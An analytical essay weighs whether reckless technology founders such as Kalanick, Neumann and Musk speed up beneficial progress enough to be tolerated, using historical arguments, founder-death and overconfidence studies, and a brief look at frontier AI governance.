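# Do reckless but capable technology leaders speed up beneficial progress, and should they be tolerated for it?

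## The argument for tolerating reckless founders, and the argument against

The builders of large technology companies have often taken big risks with other people's money, fought regulators and treated some of those around them badly. Their defenders argue that this should be tolerated because, without such people, useful technologies would arrive late or not at all. Critics reply that somebody else would have built the same technologies, that the bad conduct contributed nothing to them, or that the harm fell on people who had no say. Philosophers and historians argued over a version of this question in the nineteenth century, and venture capitalists argue over it today. It now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), where a few people run the few companies that build the most capable systems.

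Supporters and opponents of tolerating reckless founders can agree on the facts of Travis Kalanick's career and still reach opposite conclusions. Kalanick and Garrett Camp launched the ride-hailing company Uber in 2009. By June 2017 it operated in more than 80 countries, had taken about $20 billion in bookings the year before and was valued at $68 billion, according to the profile *Kalanick, Uber's disruptive driving force* (2017). Kalanick resigned that month after five shareholders demanded it.

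The business news site Quartz listed many of the complaints against Kalanick as he left: he broke laws, evaded regulators, looked through the medical records of a rape victim in India, and fought the rival company Lyft by hailing and cancelling thousands of its drivers' rides. A former engineer, Susan Fowler, had accused Uber of sexual harassment. Five years later, *The Guardian* and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the Uber Files, a leak of internal documents. Mellor (2022), in *‘Violence guarantees success’*, described a group chat from January 2016, when taxi drivers protesting against Uber were setting vehicles on fire around Paris. Colleagues worried about the safety of Uber's drivers, but Kalanick thought a counter-protest was "worth it" and wrote, "Violence guarantee[s] success." The files also describe a "kill switch", which Uber used more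 than a dozen times in six countries to cut off access to its servers during official raids. A spokesperson for Kalanick said he had never suggested exploiting violence at the expense of drivers' safety.

Apart from that denial, hardly anyone disputes the outline. *Travis Kalanick is back* (Roberts, 2026) treats the basic facts of the downfall as agreed and records how differently people judge them. Kalanick now says, "I continue to stand by every decision I made at Uber." Bradley Tusk, an early Uber investor, asks what there is to apologise for. After Kalanick's exit, more than 1,000 employees signed a petition to the board supporting him, according to *‘Nobody Cares About Uber More’* (Jenkins, 2017). In July 2026 he raised $1.7 billion for his industrial robotics company, Atoms. The backers included Uber, which had forced him out, according to *Kalanick raises $1.7B for Atoms, and Uber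 invests too* (Dina, 2026). ICIJ's *‘We co-opted democracy,’ Uber Files whistleblower tells European Parliament* quotes a critical interview with Mark MacGann, the former Uber lobbyist who leaked the files. He said that in most of the countries he covered, Uber "was not legal", and it "played with people's lives".

### Reckless, bad, or just unpleasant

People on both sides of this dispute use "ruthless", "bold" and "difficult" almost interchangeably, which makes the case for tolerance look stronger than it is. A *reckless leader* knowingly takes large risks with other people's money, safety or interests. An engineer who risks her own savings on an unlikely invention is bold, not reckless. By this standard nearly every founder who spends investors' money is a little reckless, so the debate should focus on cases where the people bearing the risk did not know its size or never accepted it.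 In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the state's permission, exposing pedestrians to a risk they had not accepted. Within hours, according to Quartz, someone filmed one of the cars running a red light.

A *bad actor* knowingly deceives, exploits or endangers others for their own ends. A reckless leader may be honest about a danger and press on because they think the goal is worth it, so they need not be a bad actor. An unpleasant boss is different from both. Tobak (2016), in *Like It or Not, Egotistical Jerks Make Great Entrepreneurs*, names Steve Jobs, Bill Gates and Larry Ellison as founders who drove their staff hard and were not nice. If he is right that such people do well, then perfectionism and a bad temper are compatible with success, but we can't conclude anything about lying to regulators.

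*Tolerance* means leaving someone in power, funding them, working for them or sparing them a penalty despite known bad conduct. Tolerating someone is different from admiring them. A board may keep a founder it dislikes because it fears for the share price, while the Quartz essay credits Kalanick with making Uber great but concludes that he had to go. Excusing someone goes further than tolerating them, because it denies that they did anything wrong. Tusk's question about the apology excuses Kalanick, whereas an investor could think he owes several apologies and still fund him.

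A reckless leader's decisions affect two groups. *Followers*, such as employees, investors, partners and customers, choose to tie their fortunes to the leader. *Outsiders* are affected without having agreed to take part. An Uber engineer with stock options is a follower, and a Paris taxi driver is an outsider.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in order, the case for tolerance goes like this:

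1. Individual leaders change whether or when a technology arrives.
2. Their recklessness or self-interest is part of what makes them effective.
3. What they bring forward does more good than their conduct does harm.
4. Where that is so, others should tolerate them.
5. This holds for frontier AI.

A founder deserves credit only for the benefits a technology brings during its *head start*, the time between its arrival and the date someone else would have delivered it. If a rival would have offered app-based rides two years after Uber did, Uber's founder earns credit for only two years of rides. If the benefits are worth *B* a year, the head start lasts *h* years and the leader's conduct causes harm *H*, the good outweighs the harm only if *B* × *h* is greater than *H*.

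Even that gives the reckless founder too much credit. Suppose an equally able but decent person would have achieved a head start of eighteen months. Then tolerating the bad conduct gained only six months, and those six months must outweigh the harm. The case for tolerance therefore depends heavily on the claim that recklessness itself helps. Someone who firmly believes in the power of great founders can reject that claim and conclude that boards should simply look for better-behaved ones.

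Recklessness also covers several characteristics that psychologists measure separately. *Overconfidence* is believing that one's chances or abilities are better than they are. An overconfident founder may be reckless without knowing it, because they don't see the risk. *Narcissism* is a personality trait marked by grandiosity, entitlement and a need for admiration, while *disagreeableness* shows in selfish, combative and manipulative behaviour. The *dark triad* combines narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). One of these could help a founder while another has no effect or does harm.

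Even if reckless founders do more good than harm, whether others should tolerate them is a moral question that measurement can't settle, because the people who benefit are seldom the people who are harmed. A net benefit in the taxi industry also doesn't by itself justify tolerating recklessness in AI, because a city can change a taxi policy it regrets, while mistakes with AI may be harder to undo.

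### From Carlyle to venture capital

The most famous statement of the belief that individuals move history comes from the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle, who said in his 1840 lectures on heroes that "The History of the world is but the Biography of great men." Carlyle wanted his audience to revere these figures and learn from them, so he is a poor guide to whether we should tolerate people we don't revere. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel came closer to that question in his lectures on the philosophy of history. He described great men who pursue their own aims and, in doing so, serve a larger purpose they may not see. He allowed that their conduct deserves moral blame, but dismissed the blame on the grounds that "so mighty a form must trample down many an innocent flower".

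George Bernard Shaw supplied the slogan for tolerating reckless founders in a maxim attached to his play *Man and Superman* (1903). He wrote that a reasonable man adapts himself to the world, while an unreasonable one tries to adapt the world to himself, and therefore "all progress depends on the unreasonable man". The maxim, which Shaw attributed to a fictional revolutionary, praises stubbornness rather than deceit.

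The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the heroic entrepreneur a place in economic theory. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), he distinguished the inventor, who has an idea, from the entrepreneur, who overcomes habit and resistance to put it into use through a new product, method or market. Schumpeter's entrepreneur wants to found a private kingdom, to fight and win, and to enjoy making things, so self-interest drives progress. Two of his other views are harder to reconcile with the modern argument for tolerating reckless founders. He held that the entrepreneur as such bears no risk, because the loss falls on whoever put up the money. And by 1942, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, he expected teams of trained specialists to make innovation routine and the heroic individual dispensable.

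Investors have since turned this argument into a rule for choosing founders. Harris (2011), in *In search of a few great 'criminals'*, wrote that the one adjective that fits every radically successful founder is "transgressive". Such people, by his account, are persistent (or bullheaded), persuasive (or flexible with the truth) and visionary (or delusional). Harris, a venture capitalist, insisted that he was not defending criminal or unethical behaviour and said he checks founders' integrity. But he also admitted to treating some bad references as good ones, such as the report of a founder who habitually promised clients features that did not exist and then scrambled to build them. A client who paid because of that promise might well call it deception, so Harris's own examples do not clearly separate transgressive founders from bad actors.

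Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wanted founders who were "naughty" rather than evil. In *What We Look for in Founders* (2010), he wrote that "They delight in breaking rules, but not rules that matter." That leaves the founder to decide which rules matter. *Be naughty*, an internal memo from Lightcone Infrastructure that later appeared on the forum LessWrong, takes up Graham's advice but acknowledges having no simple test for which rules are worth breaking. It calls naughtiness a prerequisite for moral greatness and for most forms of moral damnation.

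The most developed version of this argument comes from Kalanick's new backers at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Travis is Back* (Horowitz and Danco, 2026) draws a "lesson of Uber": when people really want a product, their everyday use of it gives the company a right to operate. Uber became essential so quickly, in city after city, that its standing with ordinary citizens overcame the political pressure to stop it. On this account, moving before permission arrives can help because it lets people try a product and judge it for themselves before incumbents can block it. Ben Horowitz was joining the Atoms board when he wrote the piece, so he isn't neutral, but the reasoning can be judged separately from his interests. Its weakness is that riders choose Uber for their own benefit, so their enthusiasm is evidence that customers gained but doesn't settle what other people lost.

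### What the critics say

The sociologist Herbert Spencer, Carlyle's sharpest contemporary opponent, wrote of the great man that "before he can remake his society, his society must make him." The psychologist William James thought this dogmatic. He answered that a community stagnates without the impulse of individuals, though he granted that the impulse dies without the community's sympathy. Later writers supported Spencer with cases of several people making the same discovery independently. Horowitz and Danco unexpectedly support him too when they call it "inevitable" that robots will do most of the world's menial work within a generation. If they are right, Kalanick can only make this happen sooner, and nobody knows by how much.

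It is harder to tell whether aggression made Uber succeed than either side admits. Quartz argues that it did, citing the 22 states that Uber persuaded to pass rules legalising its business in 2015 alone. But the same essay also describes aggression hurting the company. In 2016 Uber spent millions fighting a fingerprint check for drivers in Austin, Texas, and voters kept the check. Mike Isaac, who covered Uber for *The New York Times*, told Knowledge at Wharton that Kalanick's leadership was "too aggressive for his own good". Perhaps aggression helps a company break into a market but ruins it once it is established. Uber also had a product that people badly wanted, though, and one company's history cannot show how well it would have done with the product alone.

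Adding more famous names does not fix this. Tobak's list of difficult founders contains only people who built giant companies. It omits equally difficult founders who went bankrupt, which creates *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a trait only by its visible successes. Tobak does concede that bad behaviour is "far from a prerequisite" and names more pleasant founders who also did well, including Richard Branson.

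The technology writer Om Malik, who has known Kalanick for nearly two decades, objects to the idea that a grand purpose excuses breaking rules. Malik (2026) writes of Uber in *The Return of Travis Kalanick*, "The mission was always too important for ordinary rules to apply." By his account, Uber always treated regulators, reporters and board members as the problem. When the public learned of Greyball, a tool that Uber built to deceive regulators, the company presented it as a misunderstood safety feature. Malik does not deny Kalanick's gifts, and says that beating the taxi industry "is not nothing". But he criticizes Kalanick for blaming other people for Uber's internal failures, and says the manifesto for Atoms does much the same by dwelling on an investor's betrayal and leaving out what went wrong at Uber.

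Others worry that tolerating reckless founders encourages future founders to be reckless. Adam Neumann led the office-rental company WeWork to a valuation of $47 billion before its attempt to go public collapsed in 2019. *The non-death of Adam Neumann* (White, 2026) reports that about 8,000 employees lost their jobs, while Neumann left with $1.7 billion. In 2022, Andreessen Horowitz put $350 million into his next company. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm, defends such bets by arguing that people who have overcome a profound challenge are the most likely to overcome another. White describes a system in which a founder can "fail up" and be "rewarded rather than punished". Even if Andreessen is right about Neumann, rewarding him could encourage other founders to act the same way, and weighing only Neumann's own benefits and harms leaves out that effect.

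### Why AI raises the stakes

Horowitz and Danco expect founders to apply the lesson of Uber "over and over again" as AI and robotics spread. *Frontier AI* means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. There are few such companies because training these systems takes vast numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of money and highly sought-after researchers. Inside each company, a chief executive and a small circle decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. Shareholders cannot always overrule them. White notes that Neumann's special shares at WeWork carried ten times the ordinary voting power and gave him 65% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, which also builds advanced AI, through a similar arrangement. Competition is a weak check on any one company because of what philosophers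 call the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic decides for all, so harmful acts happen too often. If five companies could each release a dangerous system and four hold back, the fifth can still release it and expose everyone to the danger.

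## Would the technology have arrived without them?

Founders earn credit only for making a technology arrive sooner, so their contribution can be far smaller than the technology's value. Suppose a technology brings benefits of $10 billion a year for 50 years, or $500 billion in all, and its founder delivers it three years before anyone else would have. The founder's contribution is three years of benefits, or $30 billion.

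A gain of $30 billion could still outweigh a great deal of bad conduct, but a founder who starts a technology three years early may add much less, because most technologies spread slowly. Suppose the benefits in the first three years are only $1 billion a year because few people own the product yet. If the price of batteries sets the pace after that, the technology reaches its full benefit of $10 billion a year on the same date whoever starts it, and the founder has added just $3 billion. If the early start also brings every later stage forward by three years, the total gain is $30 billion. Estimating a founder's contribution therefore requires knowing whether the early start also sped up the later stages.

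Nobody knows exactly how long the head start was, either. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival would have arrived two years later and a 20% chance that it would have taken twenty. The average wait is 5.6 years. At $10 billion a year, that is worth $56 billion, of which $40 billion comes from the unlikely long delay. So a defender of great founders can accept that most are easy to replace and still think the rare exceptions justify the risk.

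### Inventions made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton later called these "multiples" and argued that they were the normal pattern in science. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the legal scholar Mark Lemley used their work to dispute the idea of the lone genius, on which he argues American patent law rests. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit within a few months of each other, and Noyce had no doubt that if his company had not done it, someone else would have "in the very near future". Thomas Edison improved a light bulb that others had already patented.

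Lemley argues that these simultaneous inventions happen because inventors draw on the same knowledge and respond to the same demand. If batteries suddenly become cheap and long-lasting, many people will think of building portable devices. We should therefore expect the first inventor to be only slightly ahead of others when the necessary knowledge and parts have just become available to everyone, and further ahead when few people could combine them.

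An inventor can also speed up a technology and then delay it. Lemley writes that the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not work very well, and that their patent lawsuits held back better machines by Glenn Curtiss and others for more than a decade. If he is right, that delay should be subtracted from the time the Wrights saved by bringing flight forward. John Howells and Ron Katznelson argue in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (IPWatchdog, 2011) that he has his facts wrong about the Wrights, Edison, James Watt and others. Lemley defended his paper in *Lemley Responds* (2011) and accused them of personal attacks.

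The general pattern holds even if Lemley is wrong about the Wrights, but it has its own weaknesses. A list of 148 shared inventions doesn't show how common they are unless somebody also counts the inventions that only one person made. It is also unclear how similar two inventions must be to count as the same, since Gray's telephone differed from Bell's and in some ways worked better. Lemley also suggests that inventors work faster when they fear losing a race for a patent. Without a rival, an inventor might have taken longer, in which case a short gap between two rivals understates what each of them contributed.

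### Found twice, built once

Even if someone else would have invented a technology, there is no guarantee that someone else would have put it into use. For company founders, this matters more than who had the idea, because their main job is to put ideas into use, which is what Schumpeter said entrepreneurs do. Lemley himself says that what Edison did really well was manufacture and sell light bulbs.

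*Revisiting the Entrepreneurial Commercialization of Academic Science* (Marx and Hsu, 2022) separates the effect of an idea from the effect of the people who had it. It uses 11,923 "twin" discoveries, reported in 23,851 papers. Twin papers come from separate teams, were published no more than a year apart, and are cited side by side by later scientists for the same result. Because the teams found the same thing, the promise of the discovery cannot explain why one team started a company and the other did not.

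Start-ups involving the original scientists took up 228 of the papers, or about 1%. A team was 9.5 percentage points more likely to start a company if it included someone with an unusually strong record of doing so, and 4.1 points more likely if a member had previously worked with such a person. When Marx and Hsu compared similar cases, the amount of venture capital invested nearby made no clear difference.

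Marx and Hsu's 1% figure leaves out discoveries that established firms licensed or that somebody else turned into a product, so the other discoveries did not necessarily go unused. Still, their comparison supports a modest version of the first premise, that given the same idea, only some people will build it. Those who did had more experience of starting companies, or knew people who did, and their teams covered a wider mix of scientific fields. The data do not measure how ruthless they were.

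In ride-hailing, by contrast, several companies were building the same service at once. Lyft and Sidecar were already arranging rides with ordinary people driving their own cars in San Francisco in 2012, and Uber, led by Kalanick, followed the next year. His defenders can still argue that he spread the service to more cities, and sooner, than Lyft would have. That may be true, but how much he sped up its spread is a separate question from whether it would have existed without him, and needs its own estimate.

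### What happens when a founder dies

To measure what leaders contribute, researchers would ideally remove some of them at random. Ordinary departures are a poor substitute because boards often push out a chief executive when the company is already in trouble. Sudden deaths, such as those in car crashes, are a better one because they have little to do with the company's prospects.

In *Founder CEOs and innovation*, Lee, Kim and Bae (2020) studied listed US companies whose chief executives died suddenly between 1979 and 2002. They counted each company's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often. When a hired manager replaced a founder, the count fell by 43.8%, even after they adjusted for research and development (R&D) spending. Inventors also left. Founder-led companies had produced more of the best patents and more of the worst, which fits a taste for risky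 research. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that these companies spent more on R&D, so founders seem to have got more out of a similar budget.

A later study found a much smaller loss. *'Til death do us part* (Fitzgerald, 2022) examined more than 200 founders of listed US companies who died or fell seriously ill while in charge, and compared each company with one of similar size in the same industry whose founder stayed on. In-house innovation fell by about 10% at the companies that lost their founders. The new managers made up for this by being 50% more likely to buy other companies, largely for their technology, and investors judged their purchases to be better. There was no significant difference in value between the two groups of companies.

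The size of the head start depends a good deal on whether we use 10% or 43.8%. Suppose, as a crude approximation, that patents measure progress. A company working at 90% of its old pace needs ten years to do nine years' work, so its founder provided a head start of one year. At 56.2% of the old pace, the same work takes sixteen years and the head start is seven. For a technology worth $10 billion a year, the founder's credit is $10 billion using the first figure and $70 billion using the second. The two studies used different samples and measures, and a few heavily cited patents can swing a weighted count, so it would be rash to base an argument on either figure alone.

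Share prices offer another test, because they reflect whether investors think a company is better off without its leader. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, collected 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at listed US companies between 1980 and 2012. They measured how far each share price moved, relative to the market, over the four trading days around the news. The average fall was about 1%, and it was the same for founders as for everyone else. But this average hides large movements in both directions. When founders under 59 died, shares fell by 5.92% on average. When founders over 65 died, shares *rose* by 7.04%. (In an earlier draft, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2016), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, had put the fall at 8.8% and the rise at 5.3%, using a slightly different sample.)

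Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control over their companies and are harder to remove, which magnifies the effect of both good and bad founders. Investors' reactions also proved well informed. Over the next three years, the companies whose shares had reacted worst failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable companies, while those whose shares had reacted best failed 5.7 points less often. A board that keeps an ageing founder because it fears the share price would fall may therefore be holding the price down.

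Most of these companies were well past the stage when a founder decides whether a technology gets off the ground. Across all the deaths in Jenter and colleagues' data, sudden or not, the average chief executive was 62 and had been in charge for 17 years. Start-ups suffer more from losing their leader. Jenter and colleagues cite Becker and Hvide (2022) on Norway and Choi and co-authors (2025) on the United States, who found that an entrepreneur's death badly damaged a young company's survival, growth and profits.

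Even so, losing a founder can set a company back more than it sets back the technology. If a company produces 40 fewer patents because its founder died, but the inventors who leave produce 30 of them at a rival, the world has lost only 10. Some of the inventors who left in the study by Lee and colleagues may have done this. Conversely, the hired managers in Fitzgerald's study filled a gap by buying patents from other companies, which helped their own firms but added no inventions to the world.

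*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to research fields after eminent life scientists died prematurely. The stars' collaborators published less in the field, but scientists who had never worked with them published more, and these newcomers' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. The newcomers seem to have been reluctant to challenge leading figures while they were alive. If dominant founders discourage rivals in the same way, a founder's death could help the industry even if it hurt the company. The benefit might be smaller than in science, because a company can keep defending its position with patents and contracts after its founder has gone.

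All of this evidence concerns founders in general, scrupulous and reckless alike. The researchers recorded whether an executive who died had founded the company, but not whether that person had lied to investors or put anyone in danger. Fitzgerald did control for overconfidence, and the results held up, so these founders apparently contributed more than an inflated belief in their own chances.

### Reusable rockets

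SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, suggests that founders can be hard to replace. Companies that launched satellites used to throw away the booster, the large first stage that lifts the rocket off the ground. In December 2015, SpaceX landed one upright after it had helped send satellites into orbit. Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin became the second US company to do this ten years later, according to Ars Technica's *The floodgates are open after another Chinese company lands a reusable rocket* (2026).

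The idea was not new. McDonnell Douglas had flown an experimental rocket that took off and landed vertically in 1993, though it never went near orbit. Blue Origin landed a smaller booster a month before SpaceX's success, after a flight to the edge of space. An orbital booster is much harder to recover because it is travelling far faster when it turns back. Blue Origin had the idea, some of the technique and one of the richest owners in the world, but it still needed another decade to land one. This suggests that reusable orbital rockets were not about to arrive without SpaceX.

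China came next, on 10 July 2026, when its state-owned rocket developer recovered the booster of a Long March 10B at sea on the rocket's first flight (Ars Technica, *China recovered its first reusable rocket*, 2026). On 19 August, the Chinese start-up LandSpace landed its Zhuque-3, whose previous attempt had ended in an explosion (Cameron, *What China's latest reusable rocket feat reveals about its space ambitions*, 2026). The booster toppled over after landing, when a fire apparently weakened one of its legs (Space Daily, *China's LandSpace stuck the landing on 19 August*, 2026).

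A landing saves money only if the booster flies again. SpaceX first reused one in March 2017, and by July 2026 its most-used Falcon 9 booster had flown 36 times, by Cameron's count. LandSpace had retested all nine engines from its recovered booster by late November. But as of early December, neither of the two Chinese boosters had flown again, according to Nexithon Technologies' *China Recovered Two Rockets in 40 Days* (2026). SpaceX landed a booster about ten and a half years before China did, and its lead in reuse is approaching ten years and still growing.

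It would be a mistake to enter "ten years" into the head-start calculation, though. The gap tells us how long rivals took in a world that contained SpaceX, and the head start depends on how long they would have taken in a world without it. SpaceX proved that landing was possible and gave others a design to study. Cameron describes Zhuque-3 as China's intended answer to the Falcon 9. Without that example, rivals might have taken even longer. On the other hand, SpaceX won contracts and hired engineers that another company could have used, and in its absence somebody might have tried harder and sooner. If a rival would have landed a booster in 2021, the head start was six years. If the world would have waited until 2035, it was twenty. The launch records cannot tell us which is closer. (People disagree about whether OpenAI sped up AI for much the same reason.)

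SpaceX's engineers and the NASA contracts that helped pay for the Falcon 9 also contributed to the gap. Crediting Musk with all of it assumes that nobody else could have led the same people to the same result. China's experience casts some doubt on that assumption but does not refute it. TechRepublic's *China Moves Closer to SpaceX* notes that state-backed and private Chinese firms had both failed at recovery before July 2026. The state developer then succeeded before the start-up did. An organisation evidently does not need a famous founder to recover a rocket once another has done it, but it is still unclear whether it needs one to do so first.

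The case also provides little evidence in favor of recklessness. SpaceX tried its early landings after the booster had finished its work for the customer, so a crash destroyed hardware that would otherwise have fallen into the sea. SpaceX bore most of the financial risk from those experiments. The approach was bold but also quite prudent, whatever one concludes about the injuries among SpaceX's workers. Musk could deserve credit for a very long head start even if his more reckless decisions contributed nothing to it.

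### Electric cars

Tesla, Musk's other famous company, had a much shorter lead. Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning started it in 2003, and Musk joined as an investor the following year and later took charge. Tesla began selling its Roadster in 2008. Mitsubishi launched an electric car in Japan in 2009, and Nissan followed with the Leaf at the end of 2010. Tesla had a longer lead in range, as its Model S could travel more than 200 miles on a charge in 2012, and General Motors didn't sell an electric car that could do this until late 2016.

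As with rockets, the timing of rivals' products depended partly on the leader. Bob Lutz, then vice chairman of GM, credited Tesla with helping to persuade the company to build its plug-in car, the Volt. Lutz is not inclined to flatter founders, since Fitzgerald quotes him saying that they are generally bad at "actually running a successful operation". But carmakers also had other reasons to build electric cars. Battery prices were falling, California required large manufacturers to sell some zero-emission cars, and China was subsidising its own industry. It therefore seems more plausible that Tesla sped up the arrival of electric cars by a few years than by a decade.

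The contrast with SpaceX probably has more to do with the two industries than with Musk, who led both companies. Dozens of firms already knew how to build cars and could buy better batteries once they existed. Very few organisations could build an orbital rocket, so when one of them moved early, hardly any others could catch up.

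## Overconfidence and the willingness to take risks

Even a ten-year head start doesn't show that recklessness helped. The best evidence for the second premise concerns overconfidence. People who overrate their chances start projects that a realist would turn down and continue with projects that a realist would quit, and some of those projects work. Economists have modelled how this could produce discoveries and have looked for signs of it in the patents of large companies.

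A founder can also take a big risk without overestimating the chance of success. Musk has said that he gave SpaceX about a one-in-ten chance when he started it. If he meant it, he went ahead even though he expected the company to fail, perhaps because he thought success would be worth the risk.

### How a false belief can lead to a discovery

*Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) models entrepreneurs who are all equally able and all wrong about themselves. One of them might be trying to make a better battery. Each month she spends money changing the design, and the new version is randomly a little better or worse than the last. She can stop at any time and sell the best battery she has made, even if her current one is much worse.

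The entrepreneur's designs do not tend to improve, but she believes they improve at a steady average rate, μ. A higher μ means more overconfidence. She knows that the other entrepreneurs believe the same about their own projects, and she thinks they are deluded.

Given her beliefs, her best strategy is to track how far the current design has fallen below her best one. She keeps going after a small fall, because the next few changes might produce a new record, and quits once the gap reaches a certain distance, *d*. The more overconfident she is, the more firmly she expects a recovery, and the larger the fall she will tolerate.

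In the full model, the entrepreneurs also care about how they rank against each other. If we leave that out, and set both the amount of randomness and the cost per unit of time to 1, the distance at which she quits is:

*d* = ln(1/(1 − μ)) / (2μ)

Her best discovery also equals *d* on average. After each new record, the chance that she quits before beating it by a small amount is that amount divided by *d*. If *d* doubles, she is half as likely to quit at each step and gets twice as far on average. The search costs *d*² on average, because a project that wanders at random takes about four times as long to move twice as far.

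| Overconfidence (μ) | Average best discovery (*d*) | Average cost (*d*²) | Net return to the entrepreneur | Net return if others gain as much as she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 1.01 | 1.01 | About 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 1.58 | 2.49 | −0.91 | 0.67 |

Raising the entrepreneur's overconfidence, μ, from near 0 to 0.8 doubles the average discovery but quadruples the cost, so her net return falls from 0.25 to about zero. A realist quits at the distance that earns her the most on average, so any overconfidence leaves an entrepreneur worse off on average.

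### Who pays for the extra discoveries

Other people can still benefit from the entrepreneur's overconfidence. The last column of the table shows the total value if each discovery is worth as much to customers and imitators as it is to her. That total rises from 0.75 for a realist to 1.00 at μ = 0.8, then falls. At μ = 0.95 she searches for so long that the total is lower than for a realist. If nobody else benefits from her discoveries, society has no reason to want her to be overconfident.

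This is a better argument for overconfident founders than most of their admirers make, but society could get the same discoveries without the overconfidence. A realist who received the whole benefit of her discovery, through a patent or a prize, would also keep going until *d* reached 1. Howes and colleagues compare overconfidence to a private subsidy for persistence. A public subsidy could have the same effect without relying on finding people who misjudge their chances by the right amount.

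The entrepreneur in the model also pays for her own search, whereas a founder who raises venture capital passes much of the cost to investors. The entrepreneur can always go back to her best design, but a company that has run out of money may be unable to. In the model, her failures also hurt no one else, which is a reasonable assumption for a disappointing battery but not for a self-driving car.

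Overconfidence improves results on average but also makes them more unequal. Howes and colleagues prove that the variance of discoveries always grows with overconfidence. In the simplified version, raising μ from near 0 to 0.8 improves the median entrepreneur's discovery by about 0.35, compared with about 2.3 for an entrepreneur at the threshold of the top 1%.

They also found, in data on up to 46 countries, that countries with more entrepreneurs tend to have more unequal incomes. This fits the model only loosely. In the simplified version, every entrepreneur's discovery doubles, which widens the gap between the top and the middle but leaves the ratio between them the same. The country data rely on measures of relative inequality, which would not change if everybody's income doubled. Many other things could also make a country both entrepreneurial and unequal.

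Another of their comparisons bears more directly on whether founders are gamblers or optimists. The best predictor of how many entrepreneurs a country had was the share of people who said they had the ability to start a business. People's stated willingness to take risks had almost no predictive value. This favours the view that founders are optimists, although some of the people who said they could start a business were presumably right about their ability.

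### Detecting overconfidence from stock options

To test the idea on real leaders, researchers need to distinguish overconfidence from confidence that the facts justify. Newspapers tend to judge this after the outcome is known. Malmendier and Tate (2015), in *Behavioral CEOs*, give the example of the 2000 merger of the internet company AOL with the media company Time Warner. The press first praised the companies as a perfect match, but after the merged company wrote off $54 billion, commentators blamed the hubris of AOL's chief executive, Steve Case.

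Malmendier and Tate had proposed a better test in 2005, based on what chief executives do with their own money. Companies pay executives partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. An executive who can buy at $10 when the share trades at $14 makes $4 by buying and selling the share. Options typically last ten years, and executives can nearly always use them after four. A chief executive's wealth and career already depend heavily on the company, so a cautious executive should cash in early and put the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classify executives as overconfident if they keep an option into its final year when the share price is already at least 40% above the fixed price.

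Some of these people might know something good about their company that investors don't. But according to *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2010), Malmendier and Tate found that, on average, these executives earned no more by holding on than they would have by cashing in and buying a broad index of American shares.

The test still misclassifies people. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, point out that an executive may hold options to put off a tax bill, or because the board forbids selling. Others may have protected themselves against a fall in the share price. When Malmendier and Tate applied their own test to two databases, the results had a correlation of only 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Before 2006, one widely used database gave only totals for each executive's options, so researchers had to estimate an average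 gain. That gain rises with the share price, so without careful adjustment the test could classify executives as overconfident because their companies had done well.

Even a perfect version of the test would leave recklessness out. Someone who holds options for too long is betting their own wealth on the company, which tells us little about whether they would gamble with other people's money or safety, or lie to a regulator. (Narcissism is a different trait again.)

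### More patents and bigger swings

Galasso and Simcoe followed 290 large American companies from 1980 to 1994, using a variant of the options test. Companies with overconfident chief executives had about twice as many patents, weighted by citations, as others in the same industry. Much of this difference came from the kind of company they led. The difference shrank to 48% after Galasso and Simcoe allowed for each company's earlier patenting, and to 28% after they also allowed for research spending and several other differences, which means overconfident chief executives were still getting more out of each research dollar.

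In the 28 cases where a company switched to an overconfident chief executive, the weighted patent count rose by 55% more than it did after other changes of leader. Most of the additional increase came from patents that attracted more citations. The unweighted number of patents rose by only 17% more, which could easily be chance.

The link between confidence and patents was much stronger where the chief executive was also chairman and president, and so had fewer people to answer to. Galasso and Simcoe take this as a sign that confidence leads to patents rather than the reverse. They argue that if a run of good inventions made executives overconfident, the number of titles they held should matter less. The argument is indirect but sensible. The link was also stronger in more competitive industries.

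*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2010) found a similar pattern between 1993 and 2003, using press descriptions of chief executives as well as their stock options to measure overconfidence. Overconfident leaders invested more in innovation and got more patents and citations for a given research budget, but they out-innovated other leaders only in innovative industries. Their companies' share returns were more volatile, but sales and profitability were no lower than at other companies, so the owners did not obviously lose from the added volatility.

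One explanation is that overconfidence offsets managers' excess caution. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they can tolerate a gamble at any one of them, but a manager has only one career and tends to avoid risk. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that a manager who overestimates the odds of success will take risks that shareholders would have wanted anyway. If that is why overconfidence helps, it should help cautious managers most, and a founder who is already bold may have no excess caution to correct.

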